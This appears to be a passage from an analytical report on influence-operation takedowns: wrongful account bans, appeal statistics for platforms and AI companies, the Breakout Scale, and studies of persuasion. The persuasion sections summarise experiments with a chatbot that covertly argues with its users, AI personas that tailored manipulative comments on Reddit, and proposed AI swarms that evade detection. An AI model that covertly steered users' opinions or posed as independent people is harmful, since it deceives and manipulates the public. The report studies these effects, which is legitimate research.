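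Access Now also attributed the loss of three Egyptian accounts to a Facebook operation against coordinated inauthentic behavior in September 2019. The accounts belonged to the activist Hend Nafea, the artist Ganzeer and the journalist Ahmad Hasan al-Sharqawi.

These well-documented cases are all several years old. Outsiders could investigate Reddit's and Twitter's errors because the companies' lists of names had become public, and the Tunisian users found one another through local organisations. A bulletin that gives only the number of accounts removed is much less useful to someone who believes theirs was one of them.

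### What mistakes cost people

People who lose an account often lose much more than the ability to speak. Some Tunisians lost their association's page, or photographs of their children and of relatives who had died. One artist had used Facebook and Instagram to show work to followers.

A user who gets an account back may still have lost an audience when it mattered. Facebook disabled the Washington event ten days before the protest. Restoring the page in September would have been useless, and even with an immediate replacement, the organizers had to find the same people again. If a platform removed 200 union members in the week before the council voted on the bus fare, an apology the following month wouldn't let them influence the vote.

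A public accusation can outlast an account restriction. Delaware told Vice that he didn't want Congress to have him listed as a Russian bot. He got his account back, but Twitter wouldn't say whether it would amend the record. Dave Shestokas, a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution, was astonished to find himself on the Hamilton 68 list. Accusations can also affect people they don't name. News that Russian accounts supported a hashtag cast suspicion on everyone who had used it. Similarly, Americans with sincere objections to data centers may now look like followers of the Chinese campaign that OpenAI described.

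Self-censorship is harder to document because people who decide not to post leave no record of it. Access Now, an advocacy group, reported that many of the affected Tunisians had lost trust in Facebook and were reluctant to start over there. But these people had already lost accounts and sought the group's help, so the report doesn't show how many others posted less after seeing what had happened.

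People who use pseudonyms or several accounts face an added risk because these ordinary precautions can make them look like campaign operators. The Omsk user probably looked suspicious because of their VPN and three accounts. In 2010 Facebook removed "We Are All Khaled Said", an Egyptian page named after a young man killed by police, because its administrator was using an "inauthentic" name. After organisations intervened, Facebook allowed the page back on condition that another administrator took over. A few months later the page called for the protests of 25 January 2011, which helped bring down President Hosni Mubarak. EFF pointed out that Facebook hadn't offered the Washington organisers the same solution.

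The drawback of that solution was that somebody else had to put their name to a page that criticised the police. Platforms can also settle such cases by checking identity documents, but this didn't always work in Tunisia, where Facebook rejected appeals from several people who had supplied theirs. Shared accounts are a further difficulty, because if five union officers run one account from different phones, no single person's identity document can explain its activity.

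### Notice and appeals in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must tell users in the EU why they removed content or restricted an account, and users can take a dispute to an independent body, as the European Commission explains. Users can also complain to the platform itself, including about posts it has shown to fewer people. These rights apply whatever the platform's reason, so a person accused of belonging to a campaign has them too.

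Platforms often reverse moderation decisions when users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that platforms had reversed 30 percent of 165 million appealed decisions. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which uses the platforms' own reports, puts the figure at 39.1 percent of 45.3 million decided complaints in the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent and YouTube 9.6 percent.

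These figures cover every kind of violation, including nudity and, on shopping sites, prohibited products, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly accuse people of running influence operations. Even for moderation in general, a reversal rate isn't a false positive rate, because people who appeal may be more likely than others to be innocent. People who were wronged may also not bother to appeal, or may fear a further penalty. Maynard counted about 1.5 million cases in six months in which YouTube suspended users for filing plainly unfounded complaints.

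Users took only 14,989 disputes to independent outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of the disputes they decided, but not always because they found the platform's decision wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions that this certified body made between April 2025 and March 2026 about platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. In 72 percent of them, the body ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the material. Where it could examine the content, it overturned 59 percent of the platforms' decisions.

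The largest gap concerns suspended accounts. By March 2026, users had sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and more than 5,000 of these fell within its remit. The centre had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 cases, and it overturned the suspension in 35 percent of those. This is the closest thing to an independent error rate for suspensions, but the sample is tiny, the platforms determined which cases it included, and it covers suspensions for all reasons.

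The procedure also works badly for people whom a platform has removed as part of a cluster. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules and judges whether the platform followed its own policy. A union member removed this way may have no such post. Her complaint about the number 14 bus is harmless, and the evidence against her is that 199 other accounts resemble hers. A reviewer would need to see the matching devices, addresses and posting times, and some explanation of why a union wouldn't produce the same pattern.

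If the platform sends nothing, she wins by default, but the decision isn't binding, so the platform doesn't have to restore her account. The centre took 65 days on average, and it doesn't cover X.

One of its account cases did end well for the user. In 2025 it reviewed a post for which TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account under the hate speech rules. It found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended that TikTok restore the post and cancel the penalty, which TikTok did. The review worked because the suspension was based on a single post that a reviewer could read.

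### Appeals to AI companies

Anthropic bans far more accounts than it used to. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest totals, and its *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 are as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
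|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

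They also leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4 percent of those it imposed, but only about 3.5 percent of banned users appealed. If the rest had been as likely to win an appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The real number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but it could still be much higher than 42,000. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bans, appeals or reversals concerned influence operations.

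According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. The listed reasons for bans include repeated violations of Anthropic's usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported country. Users on its consumer plans can still export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy. A similar option would have spared the Tunisians who lost their photographs on Facebook some of their distress.

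OpenAI promises less notice. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says it "may notify" users of its reasons when it acts against them. Users can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI may then reassess. Appeals don't always correct OpenAI's own mistakes. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained in *Account Deactivated* that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation. The reply acknowledged a "known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts and asked users who were still locked out to contact support. The issue had no stated connection with influence operations.

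OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide totals for child safety reports and government requests for user data, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports complaint data for the EU in spreadsheets published with its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The spreadsheets cover only EU users, so the Kenyan user and the Russian publicists for the Burke Institute would not appear in them even if they had appealed.

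## What influence operations achieve

Platforms accept the risk of removing real people's accounts because influence operations might change votes or policy, or mislead people about what others think. Few investigators can show how often operations have these effects. Most published ratings instead measure how far an operation's posts spread, which is easier.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed the measure that both Anthropic and OpenAI now use. Investigators rarely know what an operator was trying to achieve, so Nimmo relied on things an outsider can observe. The scale has six categories:

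- **One:** the operation stays within one community on one platform.
- **Two:** it reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
- **Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Four:** media outside the social platforms carry it.
- **Five:** celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Six:** it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

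As Brookings explains, the scale lets analysts rate an operation without measuring any change in the people it targeted. That makes it practical, but a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. If the TikTok promotion in Romania was an influence operation, the annulled election would put it in Category Six, although nobody has shown how many voters the videos persuaded.

The scale can also rate a successful campaign too low. In the bus-fare example, 200 sockpuppets on one platform would normally be Category One. Even if they persuaded the councillor with the deciding vote, the campaign would move to Category Six only if somebody could prove that the posts had changed her mind.

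*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related objection, that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but not those that work through a few relationships. One of Anthropic's cases included work of the second kind. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The operator also wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, which needed an audience of a few dozen people.

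### The 2026 ratings

Anthropic rated eight of the nine cases it published in September 2026. OpenAI rated its Burke Institute case in August.

| Campaign | Company | Category | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, fake grassroots tweets | Anthropic | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| French agency's 70 news sites | Anthropic | Two | The network's own sites and X accounts, no wider spread |
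| Malaysia, about 1,000 fake accounts | Anthropic | Two | Several platforms, no sign of reaching genuine communities |
| Iranian exile movement MEK | Anthropic | Two | The movement's own media and supporting accounts |
| Iranian state institutions | Anthropic | Three | Several platforms, with help from channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Bangladesh, invented news | Anthropic | Three | Matching videos on channels across several platforms |
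| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | Three | Activity on several platforms |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Three, lower end | Several platforms, some signs of reaching genuine audiences |
| Central African Republic, pro-Russian radio | Anthropic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic | Not rated | Established state outlets published the material |

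The ratings are rough. Anthropic put the French network in Category Two because it found no evidence that the network's content had reached anyone beyond the accounts posting it. It found no such evidence for the Bangladeshi operation's videos either, but put that operation in Category Three. It rated the MEK's operation Category Two even though the movement distributes material by satellite television and shortwave radio. The Central African operation also broadcast through a friendly station, but Anthropic rated it Category Four, perhaps because local news outlets carried its stories.

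Anthropic also wrote that the Kenyan campaign had failed to "reach or influence any real people". The scale can't show that the campaign influenced no one, and the claim that it reached no one is doubtful, since local influencers took part and presumably had some followers.

### Early bans or weak campaigns

Low ratings could mean the companies caught these operations before they found an audience. Anthropic says this happened in several cases, and it would explain why a campaign banned during drafting reached nobody.

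Some operations had plenty of time to attract an audience, however. The French agency's sites dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had several months to attract readers. Most of its articles drew little visible response. The Burke Institute's website dates from February 2025, and 18 months later typical posts promoting it still had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The data-center campaign that OpenAI exposed also had little reach.

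The campaigns that reached people generally used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material by radio, satellite or television. Results varied even there, and one matching post on a Sputnik Moldova channel had only about 2,000 views. For networks that have to build an audience from nothing, their own weakness therefore seems to explain low reach at least as much as early detection does.

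This conclusion is limited because undetected operations have no rating, and they may be more effective. Operators' own figures don't make up for the missing ratings. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one official's account, but the platform also let its users order artificial views, and someone had requested a million for the prime minister.

The ratings are a reason for platforms to be patient when they can't tell a campaign from ordinary politics. If a platform thinks a Category One network may be a union, it can ask the members for proof, because waiting a few days does little harm. It has less time when a network is spreading quickly just before a vote.

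### How far coordinated accounts carry a post

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, asked whether coordinated accounts make posts travel further than their numbers would suggest. They reconstructed how 49,331 tweets from the 2019 British general election spread from user to user. For each tweet, they counted the ordinary users who had apparently picked it up directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the highest count the same number of accounts could have achieved if ideally placed.

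Suppose three coordinated accounts passed a tweet to 12 ordinary users, and three ideally placed accounts would have passed it to 40. The coordinated accounts' influence score is 12 ÷ 40, or 0.3. In the British data, coordinated accounts had limited influence by this measure. They weren't necessarily fake, since they were identified only by their similar behavior.

The second test covered 19 retweet networks around state-backed operations that Twitter had identified. Di Marco and colleagues simulated the spread of a message from each operation's accounts, giving each user who received it one chance to pass it to each neighbour. They compared the result with simulations that started from randomly chosen accounts and from accounts in the most densely connected part of the network. Some operations did as well as the densely connected accounts or better, while others did much worse.

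These simulations assume that every connection is equally likely to pass on a message, so they measure how well placed the accounts were to spread messages, not how many people read them. Being well placed may also mean little in a network made up largely of the campaign's own accounts. In the Spanish network, 140 of the 275 accounts belonged to the campaign.

Differences in effect between operations matter more than the average effect. Because a takedown may prevent a lot or nothing, a platform has to estimate each network's reach before deciding how much risk to real users is worth taking.

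### Russian posts and American voters

The Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign is the best-known influence operation, and researchers have studied its effect on opinion more directly than that of any other. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and searched them for material from accounts that Twitter had attributed to foreign operations.

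One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and ten percent accounted for 98 percent. People who called themselves strong Republicans, the voters who least needed persuading to support Donald Trump, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The Russian posts made up less than 3 percent of the posts from these three sources.

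Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign on eight policy issues, on how far apart the candidates seemed, and on voting. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in any of these. They estimated the effect on Trump's vote at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

That interval is narrow for survey research, but American elections can be decided by smaller margins. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, so the study makes a decisive effect unlikely but doesn't rule it out. For most of the attitude questions, it could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary), and political advertising usually has smaller effects than that.

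The study has other limits. People who saw more Russian posts differed from those who saw fewer, and comparing each person with their earlier self removes only part of that difference. The data showed which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones they read, and didn't include Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active.

The finding weakens the case for removing the bus-fare posts because of their effect on voters. Suppose the fare went to a referendum, and the 200 posts reached 5,000 of 100,000 voters and changed the vote of one reader in a hundred. The posts would move 50 votes, while a platform that removed the union's campaign by mistake would silence 200 people.

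### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

AI might make such campaigns more effective, because a model can argue with each person individually. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

But participants in such experiments agree to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they don't. They built a chatbot, let registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever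 the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

| | Eight weeks, covert | One conversation, open |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

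The covert chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

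The experiment concerns a company that secretly instructs its own chatbot, but an operator with sockpuppets has a similar problem, because a persona that keeps steering strangers towards one subject becomes conspicuous. Some settings are more favourable to the operator, such as Change My View, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue with them. In a discontinued experiment there, 34 AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments in four months and tailored their replies to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). The study analysed the personas' tactics, so it doesn't show how far they would succeed elsewhere.

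These results weaken the case for a rule based on persuasive harm. Open argument had about ten times the effect of covert argument, so a platform that acted against whatever changed the most minds would act first against honest campaigners. Secrecy did not make the argument more persuasive, so the case for requiring disclosure has to rest on readers' right to know who is speaking.

### A false picture of what others think

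All the studies of persuasion measure people's own opinions. A resident could read 200 invented complaints about a bus fare increase, still think it reasonable, and wrongly conclude that almost everybody disagrees with her. She might then decide not to speak at the council meeting, but a survey of opinions on the fare would record no effect.

This harm is the main concern of Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, and work across several platforms with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents.

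One argument is that citizens adjust their views to what their peers seem to believe more than to evidence. A group's average judgment can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. If one operator supplies 200 of the judgments, readers treat that operator's opinion as 200 independent ones.

Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian results but argue that a campaign run by office workers was expensive and slow to adjust, whereas agents could test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. They say that whether the harms occur depends partly on how platforms rank posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) adds that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use, though the components exist.

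*Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* (2020) cites earlier research finding that comments under news articles changed readers' impressions of public opinion more than counts of likes and dislikes did.

For *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), Donati and Song worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to show its posts to about a million Facebook users. Some users saw the posts without comments, and others saw the same posts with two comments, which were both supportive, both hostile or one of each. Hostile comments increased reactions, replies and shares by 43 percent, from a low base of 0.020 percent of users. In a separate survey experiment, hostile comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position and reduced donations to it by 7.2 percent.

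Two strangers' comments were therefore enough to have a measurable effect on people who had never heard of them. Three details complicate the lesson for influence operations:

- The comments came from real Facebook users. Honest critics have the same effect as fake ones would, so the effect alone can't be a reason to remove anyone.
- Donati and Song explain the result mainly by attention. Hostile comments stand out and draw readers away from the post, which can happen without changing anybody's estimate of public opinion.
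- Most of the extra activity on Facebook came from people who supported the organisation. An operator who fakes opposition may provoke the other side into speaking.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups that mixed people and AI agents. Participants were paired at random for 40 rounds and described the same abstract shape, trying to match their partner's wording. When AI agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. At exactly a third, the agents supplied 61 percent of the words the group settled on. Agents told to stick to their own wording had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less.

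Choosing a word for a shape differs greatly from choosing a side on bus fares, and the players wanted to agree. Still, the result suggests that an operator's share of a conversation matters more than the number of accounts. Two hundred sockpuppets would equal 2 percent of 10,000 residents discussing the fare across a city, but they could be most of the accounts in one neighbourhood group.

An observational study of climate activism supports the broader point that opinion surveys can miss some effects. In *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), Twitter users who had contact with bots became more negative in tone, especially if they had been neutral. But they were about as likely to switch sides on the protests as similar users without such contact (7 percent versus 6 percent).

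The swarm argument is therefore plausible and only partly tested. It gives platforms a reason to remove 200 invented residents even if they persuade nobody, but not to remove 200 union members who paste the same sentence, since readers who conclude that 200 people oppose the fare are right. The paid posters in version C of the campaign distort the count only if they don't believe what they were paid to write.

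Schroeder and colleagues want detectors to look at coordination and the origin of accounts, not at whether posts are true. They concede that genuine protests also come in bursts. They also propose an optional "AI shield" that would label suspicious posts and let each user hide them or rank them lower. A mistaken label would still harm a real resident, but less than losing her account would.

### When fear of operations does the damage

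Some operations can succeed by being noticed. Facebook's security staff used the term "perception hacking" for attempts to make people believe that manipulation is everywhere, whether or not it is. During the 2018 US midterm elections, a website claiming to be linked to the Internet Research Agency published a list of Instagram accounts it said it had created. Facebook said it had already blocked most of them, but the website's claim could still make voters doubt the result.

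Eady and colleagues also suggest that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 influence campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. They found little effect on voters, but Americans continued to argue about whether Russia had decided the election, and the resulting distrust may have made some people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Eady and colleagues didn't test this, and it would be hard to separate the campaign's effect on trust from the effects of the hacking of political opponents' emails and everything else that made people suspicious.

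Companies can contribute to the problem when they announce a takedown. Facebook said that up to 126 million users could have seen the Russian material over two years, and Twitter counted 288 million views in two and a half months. Both figures were alarming, but they did not show that exposure was concentrated in a small group or how much other political material people saw. In Eady and colleagues' sample, the typical respondent had no posts from the Russian accounts in their feed in any week of the last month. An announcement that lists only the number of accounts removed leaves readers to guess how many people saw the posts.

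Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, and that opponents can discredit real people by calling them bots. A mayor who wants the fare increase could use a takedown of 20 sockpuppets to dismiss hundreds of sincere complaints. The takedown would then damage the protest even though the platform removed the right accounts.

Secrecy would avoid the alarm, but nobody outside the company could then examine the decision, and people who had trusted the fake accounts would never learn of it. A better announcement would give the reach as well as the number of accounts, state how many genuine users took part in the same discussion, and say plainly when there is no evidence of any effect. The Breakout Scale is most useful here. A "Category One" rating gives readers little information about persuasion, but it shows that the accounts in a network of 200 mostly interacted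 with each other.

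## Whether outsiders can check a company's verdict

Readers of a takedown announcement usually have only the company's word for what happened. A platform that acts against false identities could be wrong about which people are invented, and one that acts against hidden sponsors could be wrong about who paid. Either could also search harder for campaigns that hurt its business than for those that help it.

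OpenAI gave more evidence in its report of 10 June 2026 than companies usually do, but it had a commercial interest in the subject, and politicians soon cited its findings against people it had never mentioned.

### The evidence OpenAI gave

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Users in the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", generated posts blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Users in the second, "Tech and Tariffs", generated comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI tied the second cluster to accounts on X that had been claiming since late 2025 that ChatGPT had exposed their data.

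| OpenAI's conclusion | Evidence it gave | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Both clusters probably operated from China | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, use of VPNs | The number of accounts and their records |
| The data-center users probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients | A description of work reports they had uploaded | The company's name and the reports themselves |
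| The X accounts that posted the material were probably fake | Screenshots and three hashtags | A list of the accounts |
| The complaints about ChatGPT came from the same network as the tariff posts | Reposts, matching timing and creation dates | A list of the accounts |
| Those complaints were false | OpenAI's statement | How it had checked |
| Hardly anyone outside the operation engaged with the posts | A Category One rating on the Breakout Scale | The number of posts and views |

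Language and VPN use are weak evidence by themselves. Many people outside China write Simplified Chinese, and anyone inside the country needs a VPN to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't allow access from there. The uploaded reports are much stronger evidence because they contain things a union officer would have no reason to write. In one report, about Facebook, the users described building everyday personas, having their accounts interact so that the engagement would look organic, and keeping backup accounts. They also planned to operate the accounts separately so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination.

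OpenAI did not claim to know for certain who had given the orders. It called the link to a private company likely, and it couldn't establish which institution the tariff users belonged to, although one of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

The evidence is thinnest for the accounts complaining about exposed data, the point that concerned OpenAI most directly. None of them seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not use its private records and relied on public behavior. Some had reposted one of the tariff cluster's posts. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

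All of that together is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a person who joins X to complain about a company also has a new account and few followers. X has suspended the accounts in question, so readers can't look them up. OpenAI was also investigating a complaint against itself, using records nobody else could see.

### A sound ban and a bad inference

OpenAI did not need to settle the difficult parts of the attribution, such as who paid the users, in order to ban them. They had posed as Americans, which breaks OpenAI's rule against deceit, and had evaded a regional block. OpenAI also didn't need to decide whether data centers raise electricity bills. Some of the posts linked to genuine news stories about rising prices in a power grid operator's auctions.

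None of this is evidence about Americans who make the same argument. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the operation had not created the debate, which "existed already," according to *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report republished by Michigan Public.

Polls support him. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center where they live, including 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans (Andy Lee Roth, *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, 2026). Only 53 percent would oppose a nuclear power plant. A University of Pennsylvania survey in August put opposition to local data centers at 61 percent, up 12 points since the winter.

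Opposition grew quickly between August 2025, when registered voters were evenly split, and May 2026, when opponents outnumbered supporters 71 to 21 percent, according to two Heatmap polls cited in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026). Polls can't show where people got their opinions. The Chinese accounts were active during that period, but their posts can't have moved public opinion by that much because almost nobody read them.

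### How politicians and the industry used the finding

The claim that China was behind the opposition predates OpenAI's report. In May 2026, technology trade groups said they had tracked waves of foreign posts against data centers, but admitted they couldn't say how many came from China or its proxies, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Their examples included accounts in Poland, Africa and South Asia, and a Bangladesh-based Facebook page called "Indiana Life" with 44,000 followers. A foreign location doesn't show that a government is involved, as X's location labels had already shown.

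Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is backing a huge data center in Utah, said his staff had examined IP addresses and found that a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, were "cells" working for the Chinese government. Both organizations denied it. O'Leary also named individual employees, some of whom had already left, and did not respond to NPR's questions.

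According to the nonprofit, he had also claimed that millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party were involved. NPR found that the nonprofit's tax filings showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. NPR could test the claim because American nonprofits have to file their finances publicly, but there is no similar filing for takedowns.

Members of Congress then wrote a series of letters:

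- **4 June:** Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence. They pointed to funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. TechNet, a technology trade group, described this evidence as compelling.
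- **10 June:** On the day OpenAI published, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, asked the Justice Department to investigate. He acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs. His letter relied on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, and did not cite OpenAI.
- **21 July:** Six House Republicans asked the department to investigate advocacy groups and nonprofits. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), OpenAI's report is the first source cited. They did not mention that OpenAI had found almost no reach.

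The July letter makes the worst use of the evidence. OpenAI had described fake accounts run from abroad and found no connection to American organisations or their funding, yet the six members cited this as a reason to ask whether groups that campaign on data centers should register as foreign agents. A residents' association could become a suspect because strangers in China had copied its complaint, and it can't prevent this. Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes one organisation denying that it requested or approved help from fake accounts that promoted its material.

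FDD, a Washington research institute, stated the attribution more firmly than OpenAI had. OpenAI thought a contractor was working for provincial governments, while FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) described operators "working on behalf of Beijing". FDD recommended sanctions on such contractors and intelligence support for the American companies they target. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), implied an effect that OpenAI had specifically said it did not find.

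OpenAI's report on the China-linked accounts repeatedly said their posts had little effect, but it also called data centers a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth. That is a political argument in a document that readers are supposed to take as an investigator's finding. TNW's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI needs data centers to meet demand for its products. The company also benefits if people see opponents of data centers as foreign-driven. This is a good reason to let someone else examine its evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence false.

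### One outside check

In late August X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. It didn't name any accounts or say how many people had seen the posts. Axios couldn't establish whether X had suspended the accounts (*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026).

Darren Linvill, who co-directs a disinformation research center at Clemson University, was able to check part of X's claim. One of X's screenshots included an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", which OpenAI had also listed in June. Linvill searched for it in Clemson's data from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement, and concluded that X had probably suspended them before they could attract followers, according to TNW's *X said Chinese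 bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

His search covered less than a third of the 200 accounts and would have missed any that didn't use the hashtag. Still, one detail in a screenshot X had published let him show that this part of the campaign was tiny and was probably the one OpenAI had described. His findings also suggest that X's August announcement described activity it had dealt with in the winter. When a company publishes no dates, readers can mistake an old takedown for a current threat.

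Graphika, a social media analytics company that had tracked the subject for a year, was also doubtful. It told WIRED, for the article *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, that Americans were leading the conversation. The two exceptions it had seen were a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned American technology companies and some Facebook pages run from Bangladesh that may exist only to make money.

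Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) makes the strongest case for taking the foreign activity seriously. Alethea, which monitors online risks for clients, counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months. It also described a Russian operation that invented stories about particular facilities. But the state outlets published openly, and the invented stories in its examples concerned a data center in Armenia. Alethea describes the American opposition as homegrown.

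Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data-center propaganda came from a large technology company with a stake in construction, according to TNW. X fits that description because its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that run on data centers. Alethea is an exception, though it sells services to companies that worry about such campaigns.

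Politicians drew conclusions without waiting for better evidence. Senator Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, repeatedly said that China was partly responsible for the opposition, according to Alabama Daily News (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said after restricting construction there that China was trying to influence the debate, but that his own constituents had persuaded him to act.

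### How takedown reports began

Companies publish these reports because of political pressure after the 2016 election, and François and douek argue that the reports' form is largely accidental. Facebook's first paper on the subject, in April 2017, said only that its data did not contradict the US government's attribution to Russia. Google acknowledged its own investigation the day before its executives had to testify to Congress. Some platforms briefly told users that they had interacted with Russian accounts, and Twitter notified about 1.4 million people. No major platform has kept up the practice.

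By 2020 companies were making these statements routinely, but each disclosed different things. Facebook published monthly totals with sample posts and sometimes gave outside researchers early access to the pages. Twitter released whole sets of tweets. Google wrote a sentence or two about each campaign and supplied no posts. By August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three.

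Those totals are a poor measure of how many operations each company had, because the categories differed. Twitter archived only campaigns it could attribute to a state. Facebook reported the Rally Forge network, which had paid teenagers to post for Trump, as coordinated inauthentic behavior. Twitter suspended hundreds of the network's accounts but never included it in the archive. Google and Twitter listed "Spamouflage", a large pro-China network, in their disclosures, but Facebook did not.

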